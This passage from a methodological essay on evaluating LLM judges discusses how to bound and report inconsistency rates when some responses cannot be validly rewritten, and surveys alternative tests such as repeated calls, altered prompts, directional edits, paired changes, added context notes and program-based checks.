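Causal inference, the study of how to estimate the effects of actions from data, deals with the same problem through a condition called positivity, which requires that every kind of person in the population has some chance of receiving each action being compared. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) gives the example of estimating how pregnancy affects heart health for everyone in the United States. Some people cannot become pregnant, so their heart health under pregnancy is undefined.

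They call this a deterministic violation. In a stochastic violation, the action is possible for a group, but nobody from that group in the sample happened to take it. One of their tables includes a group of 15 people who all took the action. Perhaps nobody in that group could have avoided it, or perhaps each had a 1% chance of avoiding it. In the second case, there would still be about an 86% chance that all 15 took it, so we can't tell from the data alone which is true.

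In a judge benchmark, the action is rewriting the response. An infeasible perturbation is like a deterministic violation, and a failed search is like a stochastic one. Both leave an empty cell in the results. More attempts can find a rewrite that the generator missed, just as a larger sample can fill a gap left by chance.

Zivich and colleagues suggest, as one remedy for a deterministic violation, redefining the population to include only people for whom both actions are possible. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* notes that this restriction also changes the quantity being estimated. Likewise, an average over only the responses that can be rewritten is a different quantity from an average over all responses.

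The comparison is imperfect because positivity usually matters when researchers compare different people, whereas a rewriting test compares two versions of the same response. Zivich and colleagues also allow bounds as a remedy for deterministic violations, which makes sense if the outcome is imaginable. For example, doctors shouldn't give penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it, but it happens by mistake, so the outcome has a value. The floor plan may be similar, because a very careful editor might manage to rewrite it. An answer that must be one exact string has no valid rewrite, so there is no outcome to bound.

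### Bounds on a rate of 4.02%

Suppose each of the 81 excluded candidates had a valid rewrite that had not been found, and that all candidates count equally. The annotators kept 71.3% of the candidates, and the judge changed 4.02% of its verdicts on those. If it would have changed none of its verdicts on the other 28.7%, its overall rate is 0.713 × 4.02%, or about 2.9%. If it would have changed all of them, the rate is 2.9% + 28.7%, or about 31.6%.

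The gap between the two ends of the range is 28.7 points, the same as the share of missing candidates. The two are always equal when nothing is assumed about the missing values, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains in a review of such methods.

The upper end assumes that the judge changes every verdict on every missing rewrite, so it is not an estimate. On the rewrites the annotators kept, no judge changed more than 8.2% of its verdicts, even when unreadable replies count as changes. If the missing rewrites had that rate, the overall rate would be about 5.2%. For the overall rate to double to 8.0%, the judge would have to change about 18% of its verdicts on the missing rewrites. That would be surprising, but the data don't rule it out.

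Statisticians have long found worst-case bounds too wide to be very useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that in 1953 William Cochran tried them on surveys with missing answers and abandoned them because the results were so conservative. The bounds can still prevent overconfidence. If two judges' rates differ by one point on the kept rewrites, the benchmark alone can't establish which judge is steadier on all answers.

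The bounds also depend on how the candidates are weighted. The published formula counts constraints, so excluding a rewrite of a response with ten constraints removes ten comparisons. By this count, the benchmark kept 946 of 1,306 comparisons (72.4%), which gives bounds of about 2.9% and 30.5%. The weighting makes little difference here because the excluded candidates had nearly as many constraints as the kept ones, averaging about 4.4 compared with 4.7. If the exclusions had mainly affected responses with many constraints, the upper bound would have been much higher.

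At least 41 of the 81 excluded cases could not be rewritten without changing what is graded. These cases have no score to bound, so they should be left out of the calculation.

| Assumption about the 81 exclusions | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All missing, each candidate counts equally | 2.9% | 31.6% |
| All missing, each constraint counts equally | 2.9% | 30.5% |
| 41 infeasible and 40 missing, each candidate counts equally | 3.4% | 20.0% |
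| All infeasible | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The last row looks the most precise only because its claim is the narrowest. Its 4.0% covers every candidate that could have had a valid rewrite, and the benchmark provides no evidence about the rest.

### Comparing tests that cover different items

Some researchers report where a test can be used. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) estimates the risk that a panel of LLM judges has reached the wrong verdict on an item. It combines up to three warning signs: uncertainty in the panel's overall preference, a judge whose confidence doesn't fit the other judges' verdicts, and sensitivity to perturbations.

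One of their tables lists the five benchmarks and whether each allows the third measure. Chatbot-Arena, LLMBar and LLMEval² do, while HaluEval and MMLU don't, because for those two the team reused existing verdicts that came only from the original judging conditions. New runs could supply the missing measure. The perturbations are also easier to apply than rewrites, because they swap the order of two answers or change the rubric without altering the answers themselves.

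If the third measure is unavailable, Ba and colleagues' formula combines the other two, which can change an item's score substantially. On one Chatbot-Arena item, every judge chose the same wrong answer. The item's risk score was 0.967 out of 1, mostly because the verdicts were extremely sensitive to perturbation. Without that measure, the same formula would have given about 0.58. Ba and colleagues' rankings are sound because they rank items only within each benchmark, where every item has the same measures, but it would be a mistake to compare the risk scores of MMLU and Chatbot-Arena items.

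The same problem affects averages for two kinds of rewrite, paraphrasing and reorganizing. In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 responses with five constraints each. An editor can paraphrase all of them but can reorganize only the 60 that are loose prose, because the other 40 are instructions in a required order.

| Operator | Verdicts changed on prose | Verdicts changed on ordered steps | Average reported |
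|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Paraphrase | 6 of 300 (2%) | 24 of 200 (12%) | 30 of 500 (6%) |
| Reorganization | 12 of 300 (4%) | Not possible | 12 of 300 (4%) |

On the 60 prose responses, where both operators work, paraphrasing changes 2% of verdicts and reorganization changes 4%. Paraphrasing has the higher overall average only because it also covers the ordered steps, which are harder for this judge. A fair comparison uses only the 60 shared responses. The 12% of verdicts that paraphrasing changes on ordered steps is still worth reporting, but separately.

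Lee and colleagues conclude that judges are often more sensitive to changes in the judging prompt than to changes in the response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, for example, changed 6.18% of its verdicts when the prompt changed. But the two kinds of test are not directly comparable, because the prompt tests cover all 141 responses equally, while the rewriting tests leave some out and count others twice. The conclusion may well be right, but to confirm it, Lee and colleagues would need to recalculate the prompt rates with the same responses and weights as the rewriting tests.

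They also combine paraphrases and reorganizations into one rate. A fair comparison of the two would have to use only the 60 to 92 responses that have both.

Requiring complete results can exclude a much larger share of responses than the share of scores that are missing. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, the Qwen judge was missing only 0.6% of its scores, but they were spread over 53 responses, so an analysis that needs all seven scores would lose 4.4% of the responses. A builder comparing many operators may do better to compare them two at a time.

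Hassell and colleagues avoid part of the problem by choosing one set of operators for each dataset and using it for every judge. Their results table has a dash where a test doesn't apply. For example, they don't run directional tests on judges that choose between two responses, because making the better response worse may still leave it ahead. A dash is more informative than a zero and keeps the case out of any average.

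### What a benchmark should publish

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, offer a useful way to record excluded cases. They test whether a language model agrees with its own earlier work, for example by having it write a question and then answer it. They choose the questions before running any model. If a test's conditions aren't met, they leave that case out of the score but keep it in the logs, and they don't substitute another question. They also report how often each condition excludes a case.

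Avoiding substitutes matters because replacing every awkward item leaves a benchmark of items that are easy to rewrite, while its coverage looks complete. One drawback of the method is that some of its conditions depend on the model, such as whether it answered the original question correctly, so two models can be scored on different questions. Scoring both on the questions they share would fix this.

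A benchmark that rewrites responses should publish its coverage for each operator and each type of constraint. Lee and colleagues report the number of kept rewrites by operator and difficulty, but not by constraint type. They do report inconsistency by constraint type, so readers can see how consistent a judge was on format constraints, for example, but not how many of those constraints the test covered.

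It should also give a reason for each exclusion. The FDA recommends planning to collect the reasons for missing data, since a patient recorded as lost to follow-up may have stopped treatment because it wasn't working. For rewrites, four outcomes would cover most cases.

| Outcome | What to record | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| No valid rewrite exists | The constraint that fixes the text | Narrow the claim |
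| Only trivial changes are valid | The smallest change that would have counted | Narrow the claim, or report trivial changes separately |
| Generator declined | The number of attempts and any reason given | Treat as missing until a person checks it |
| Annotators rejected the rewrite | The rewrite and the label it changed | Treat as missing until a person checks it |

The excluded responses should be public too, along with any failed rewrites. Nobody can check a claim of infeasibility without seeing the response, and a reader may find a rewrite that the builders missed, such as "falls" for the pond response. Lee and colleagues print two of their 81 exclusions, which illustrate the problem but are too few to check how common it is.

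A benchmark's builder should report two scores for each operator, one on all the responses where that operator worked and one on only the responses where every operator worked. Each score should include the number of responses it is based on. If every operator worked on only a very small set of responses, the builder should say that the operators can't be compared.

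## Other ways to test a judge when the answer cannot be rewritten

The floor plan and "R-rated" have no usable rewrites, but both responses remain in the benchmark and every judge graded them. A tester can still change almost everything else in the judging task, or edit the answer in a way that should change its grade. These tests don't measure stability under rewording, so their results can't replace the missing score.

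### Repeated calls and altered judging prompts

Lee and colleagues measured how often a judge changes its verdict on an identical task by sending each task five times at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the model's word choice somewhat random. They then set the temperature to 0, which removes most of that randomness, and altered the judging prompt by changing the order of the constraints, the layout of the constraint list, or the order of the prompt's sections. The labels should stay the same each time, and no response has to be left out.

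| Judge | Any change in five calls | Two calls compared | Altered prompt | Rewritten response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 6.58% | 3.32% | 2.91% | 4.02% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 5.21% | 2.51% | 6.18% | 4.02% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning | 2.94% | 1.55% | 5.66% | 4.48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.38% | 18.07% | 10.52% | 4.45% |

The "any change in five calls" rate counts a constraint as inconsistent if any of the five verdicts differs, so it is bound to be higher than a rate based on two verdicts. The "two calls compared" rate corrects for this by counting the share of pairs that disagree. Five calls make ten pairs, so if one verdict differs from the other four, four pairs disagree and the constraint adds 0.4 to the count instead of 1.

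The choice of measure can change whether rewriting a response or repeating a call appears to cause more inconsistency. Lee and colleagues write that rewriting generally causes less, which is true of the five-call rate for most judges. But when only two calls are compared, repetition causes less in six of the eleven judge settings they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning. Even this comparison is imperfect because the temperatures differ. A tester who wants to know how much of a change is noise should repeat the call at the same temperature as the main test.

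These tests are poor substitutes for rewriting. Across the eleven settings, the rank correlation with the rewriting rate is about 0.64 for altered prompts and only about 0.10 for repeated calls. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, changed at least one of five verdicts on 24.2% of constraints but had the lowest rewriting rate, 3.59%. The correlations are rough because the eleven settings cover only seven models.

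Counting unreadable replies as inconsistent raises Llama's inconsistency rate for altered prompts from 10.52% to 27.58%, so between 17% and 19% of those comparisons must have involved an unreadable reply, depending on how the lower rate treats them. When Llama judged rewritten responses with the usual prompt, the same change raised the rate only from 4.45% to 6.17%, so the altered prompts seem to have caused most of the unreadable replies. Reporting only the lower rate would hide a problem that matters to anyone who has to process the replies.

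A judge's settings can also affect its five-call rate. Turning on reasoning raised the rate from 2.94% to 14.09% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but slightly lowered it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A changed verdict can be an improvement. When an altered prompt changed whether a verdict matched the gold label, it corrected the verdict in 36% to 58% of cases, depending on the judge.

For "R-rated", reversing the list of constraints is a good test. The judge then has to decide whether the explanation is free of emotion before deciding whether there is an explanation. The correct label is "no" in either order.

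### Edits that should change the grade

It is easy to break an answer on purpose when nearly any edit breaks it. The edits to "R-rated" tried earlier all work as directional tests because each has a known effect on the whole label vector. The effects of editing an essay are harder to predict.

MAWILE, Hassell and colleagues' tool for auditing judges, includes seven directional operators. Six damage the response by removing its last part, breaking a format requirement, adding an unsupported claim, introducing an error, omitting required content, or replacing the answer with a needless refusal. The seventh adds an unmet requirement to the user's request, which suits fixed answers particularly well because it leaves the answer unchanged.

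A validation agent checks that each edit does the intended damage. The tool then skips directional tests on responses that the judge has already failed or given the lowest score, because they can't lose any more marks. The next table shows how often each judge lowered its verdict after a damaging edit. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The models Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 wrote the edits.

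| Judge | MT-Bench, Qwen's edits | MT-Bench, Kimi's edits | GSM8K, Qwen's edits | GSM8K, Kimi's edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.9% | 65.4% | 41.1% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.4% | 68.9% | 48.6% | 67.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.4% | 53.0% | 10.0% | 9.2% |

Gemma graded about 90% of the original GSM8K answers correctly but changed its grade after only about one in ten damaging edits. Some of those edits may not have made the solution wrong, in which case Gemma was right to keep passing it. The detection rate also depends on which model writes the edits, because damage can be obvious or subtle. Switching between Qwen and Kimi moved the detection rate by 7.5 points on average, while the rate of grade changes after harmless edits moved by 0.5 points.

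In an audit of 250 MT-Bench items, DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed every format violation that the tool injected, although it was much better at noticing unmet requirements. Any drop in score counted as a detection, so random variation alone should have produced a few detections in a large sample. The zero detection rate may therefore come from a small number of items. It is still a concern for using this judge on structured outputs, because they are most likely to fail by violating the format.

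When a task requires an exact string, any change to that string makes a "yes" from the judge wrong, so testers don't have to decide how bad the damage is.

A directional test can't show whether a judge is stable. A judge might detect every broken wall in a floor plan and still change its verdict when someone rewords a label. The test also depends on the judge's original verdict. If the judge already marked "R-rated" as missing the required string, its verdict can't fall any further, so different judges may be tested on different items.

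### Changing the instruction and the answer together

When an instruction fixes the wording of the answer, a tester can change both together and keep the same grade. For "R-rated", this means writing "Rated R" in the instruction, the constraints and the answer. The answer still contains exactly the required string and still lacks an explanation, so its labels remain yes, yes, no, no, no.

The labels carry over because each constraint concerns the relation between the instruction and the answer. Let σ be the replacement, and let g(I, c, y) be the correct label for response y on constraint c under instruction I. The test is valid if

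g(σ(I), σ(c), σ(y)) = g(I, c, y)

for every constraint. This holds when the constraints treat the replaced word as an arbitrary string, but can fail when its spelling, length or meaning matters. Suppose the response "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops by a birch." must include "pond" and avoid the letter "e". Replacing "pond" with "lake" everywhere satisfies the new keyword requirement but adds an "e". "Pool" works. The new word should also be absent from the original text, or the replacement will merge two things that used to be separate.

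In a floor plan, replacing "|" with "!" in the instruction, the constraints and the drawing keeps every wall in its column. Replacing "kitchen" with "laundry" also keeps the walls aligned because both words have seven letters, but a longer word would push the walls out of line.

Hassell and colleagues have an operator of this kind that renames people and other entities in both the user's request and the response. It is meant to find social biases, since a judge shouldn't grade an answer differently because the person in it has a different name.

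Changing the instruction along with the answer creates a new item matched to the old one. The judge is then answering a slightly different question, so a changed verdict could come from either the instruction or the answer. "Rated R" might also be harder to check than "R-rated", for instance because a judge reads it as two ordinary words. Counting a changed verdict as instability under rewording would mix up these causes.

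Changing the instruction and the answer separately, as well as together, helps tell them apart. The table gives the correct label for whether the response uses the required string.

| | Answer is "R-rated" | Answer is "Rated R" |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction requires "R-rated" | yes | no |
| Instruction requires "Rated R" | no | yes |

A judge that compares the strings grades all four cases correctly. A judge that accepts any answer with the same meaning outputs "yes" every time, and one that only recognises the more familiar label outputs "yes" only when the answer is "R-rated". These last two judges each grade two cases correctly, but they make different mistakes. Testing only the two matching cases would not distinguish the judge that compares the strings from the one that accepts any wording with the same meaning.

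### The same change to both answers of a pair

If a judge compares two answers, an edit can lower the quality of both without changing which is better. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, used this idea to test reward models, which score responses so that developers can train other models on the scores. They point out that even putting quotation marks around a response can be considered worse style, which would justify a lower score. If both responses get the quotation marks, their order should stay the same. The requirement is

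RM(x, y₁) > RM(x, y₂) if and only if RM(x̃, ỹ₁) > RM(x̃, ỹ₂)

where RM is the score, x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and the marks above the letters show the versions after the change.

This makes some structured outputs testable. For Python programs, Wu and colleagues used a tool that shortens variable names and strips unnecessary spaces, which makes the programs harder to read without changing what they do. Nine of the ten reward models lost between 1 and 18 points of accuracy at choosing the better program, and the tenth gained 3. In another test, Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs.

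They also changed the two answers in different ways. Adding "# bad" to each line of the better program and "# good" to each line of the worse one cut accuracy by 35 to 86 points. In their mathematics source data, the better solution always put its final answer in a box and the worse one always put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, which suggests that it had partly learned to pick the boxed answer. These models were among the best available in December 2024, so newer ones may do better.

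A change in accuracy can understate how many preferences changed, because corrections cancel out new mistakes. When both programs had "# bad" on every line, one model's accuracy rose from 70% to 91%. Although its accuracy improved, the model must have reversed its preference on at least a fifth of the pairs. The inconsistency rate used by Lee and colleagues avoids this problem by counting every change.

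Wu and colleagues average each result only over the items to which the change applies. They don't paraphrase mathematics or code, for example, and they leave out items that a change failed to alter. They compare accuracy before and after the change on the same items. One model was 92% accurate on the full set but 96% accurate on the Python programs, so subtracting its score on altered programs from 92% would have understated the drop in accuracy.

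The method fails when the change removes the difference between the two answers. Suppose an instruction requires a variable called "total_sum", and two programs differ only in whether they use that name. Shortening the variable names makes both programs equally wrong, so the judge has no ranking to preserve. Likewise, if one floor plan is fully enclosed and the other has a gap, adding stray spaces inside both can leave neither enclosed.

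A change that damages both answers is acceptable if they still differ in some other way. In the game-rating task, "R-rated. Contains gore and strong language." meets all five constraints, while "R-rated" alone meets two. Changing the label to "Rated R" in both makes each answer fail one more constraint, but the longer answer is still better, with four constraints met against one.

A tester also needs a second answer, which benchmarks of single responses don't supply. A stable ranking doesn't guarantee stable scores. Wu and colleagues found that some changes barely affected accuracy but shifted the scores a lot. This matters when developers use the scores themselves in training.

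### Changing the text around the answer

A tester can leave the answer unchanged and add information that shouldn't affect its grade. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added short notes to answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. The notes named the model that supposedly wrote the answer, gave the opinion of earlier reviewers, described how carefully the author had revised the answer, or identified the author's social group.

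Llama 3.1 8B gave the original answers an average of 5.84 out of 10. A note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered the average to 4.28. Oddly, a note that most reviewers liked the answer also lowered the average, to 5.38. A claim that the answer had been carefully revised raised the average to 6.61. Llama is an old, small model. Of the seven judges in the study, GPT-4.1 was least affected by unfavourable cues, although that comparison also includes cues that edit the answer itself.

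Xu and colleagues attached these notes to the beginning or end of the answer. This works for ordinary questions but can break a format constraint. Their "GPT-4:" prefix would turn "R-rated" into "GPT-4: R-rated", which isn't the required string. A note after the pond response would add a third sentence to an answer that must have two. If a floor plan's outer walls must enclose all the text, a note below the plan would violate that rule. A judge that lowered its grade in any of these cases might just be applying the constraint.

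To avoid this, the added text must clearly lie outside the answer. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) mark where each answer starts and ends, and add most of their notes after the last mark. The judging prompt that Lee and colleagues use has a heading above the response but no mark where the response ends, so a note placed after the response could look like part of it. A tester would need to add an end mark or put the note somewhere else.

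Lukassen and colleagues tested judges that choose between two answers. They left both answers unchanged and either added a note to the prompt or swapped the order of the answers. One note claimed that up to 90% of people prefer the worse answer, and another described an assistant's favourite food. To separate these effects from noise, they sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the repeat.

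This subtraction can understate an effect but doesn't exaggerate it. Suppose a note alone would change 20 of 100 verdicts, and chance alone would change 10. If the two are independent, both act on about 2 of the same verdicts, and because a verdict has only two possible values, those 2 change back. The tester sees 18 + 8 = 26 changes, subtracts 10, and reports 16 instead of 20.

By this measure, swapping the answers changed 37 of 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but only 1 to 6 for the five language models from 2026. For the newer models, the claimed majority changed 1 to 6 verdicts and the food note changed 1 to 7. A harmless note that an assistant is a software engineer changed at most 2. This note serves as a control, because adding any sentence might change a judge's verdict, whatever the sentence says.

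Some judges still have this problem. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Swapping the answers changed between 8 and 24 of 100 verdicts for these models.

A judge that passes such tests can ignore irrelevant context, but it might still misgrade an answer that is worded differently. Some notes are also more relevant than they look. If 87% of real reviewers found an answer unhelpful, a judge of helpfulness could reasonably take that into account, but it should make no difference to a judge deciding whether a response says "R-rated".

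### Letting a program do the checking

A program can check some constraints without a language model. Lee and colleagues note that IFEval, an earlier benchmark of instruction following, focuses on constraints that can be verified objectively. A program that compares a response with "R-rated" gives the same verdict every time, so a tester only needs to check whether its rule is right.

In the game-rating task, a program that only counts the characters after "R-rated" would wrongly return "yes" for the length limit when there is no explanation, so it has to check first that one exists. It also needs a definition of "partial", because it can't assign that label by judgement as people can.

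A program can check a floor plan's enclosure too. It starts in the blank space around the drawing and moves one character at a time, up, down, left or right. It can't enter a "|" or move between an underscore and the character directly below it. If it reaches a room label, the outer wall has a gap. On the small plan with a bedroom, bathroom and living room, it never gets past the outer walls. After the careless change from "BED" to "BEDROOM", it reaches the "H" of "BATH". Interior walls need a similar check.

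Programs are much less useful for deciding whether a game's content deserves an R rating, or whether a drawing represents a floor plan at all. Even the enclosure check assumes that the drawing uses the right characters and a fixed-width font.

When grading responses, the program can check the constraints it handles well and leave the rest to the judge. It can also supply the correct labels for testing the judge. For example, a tester could shift one wall of a sound floor plan in hundreds of ways, have the program label every version, and see which gaps the judge misses. Having human annotators label that many drawings would be expensive.

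### An order for using the tests

A designer who finds no valid rewrite for a response can start by writing programs to check whichever constraints a program can check. These programs can also label the edited answers in later tests. It then makes sense to begin with tests that leave the answer unchanged, because edits to the answer need more checking, and joint changes and pairs need new material.

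| Step | Floor plan | "R-rated" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write programs for computable constraints | Wall characters and enclosure | Required string, presence and length of the explanation |
| 2. Repeat the same call | All five labels stay the same | All five labels stay the same |
| 3. Alter the judging prompt | Reverse the constraints; labels stay the same | Reverse the constraints; labels stay the same |
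| 4. Add a note outside the answer | Labels stay the same | Labels stay the same |
| 5. Edit only the answer | Replace both wall characters; the label for wall characters falls to "no" | Write "Rated R"; the label for the required string falls to "no" |
| 6. Make the same edit everywhere | Labels stay the same | Labels stay the same |
| 7. Edit both answers of a pair | Compare with a correct plan and replace the wall characters in both; the correct plan stays better | Compare with an answer that has a good explanation and write "Rated R" in both; the longer answer stays better |

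In step 5, the designer should choose an edit that can still change a label. Closing every gap in the floor plan would work, since the enclosure label should then rise to "yes", but breaking another outer wall would be useless as a test. A person should check the other four labels after any edit, because a new wall could affect whether the drawing shows the right apartment.

Repeating the call before running the other tests makes their results easier to interpret. If a judge changes its verdict on the wall characters in two of five identical calls, a single changed verdict after the edit in step 5 is weak evidence that the new characters caused the change. The designer would then need to run both versions several times and compare how often each gets a "yes". If the judge is steady in step 2 but fails step 6, the designer can next test the instruction and the answer separately, as in the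 table for "Rated R", to find out which caused the change.

An evaluation should report each step's results separately, with the number of responses the step covered. An average across steps would combine verdicts that should have stayed the same with verdicts that should have changed, so a judge that never changed its verdict could get the same average as one that always did.
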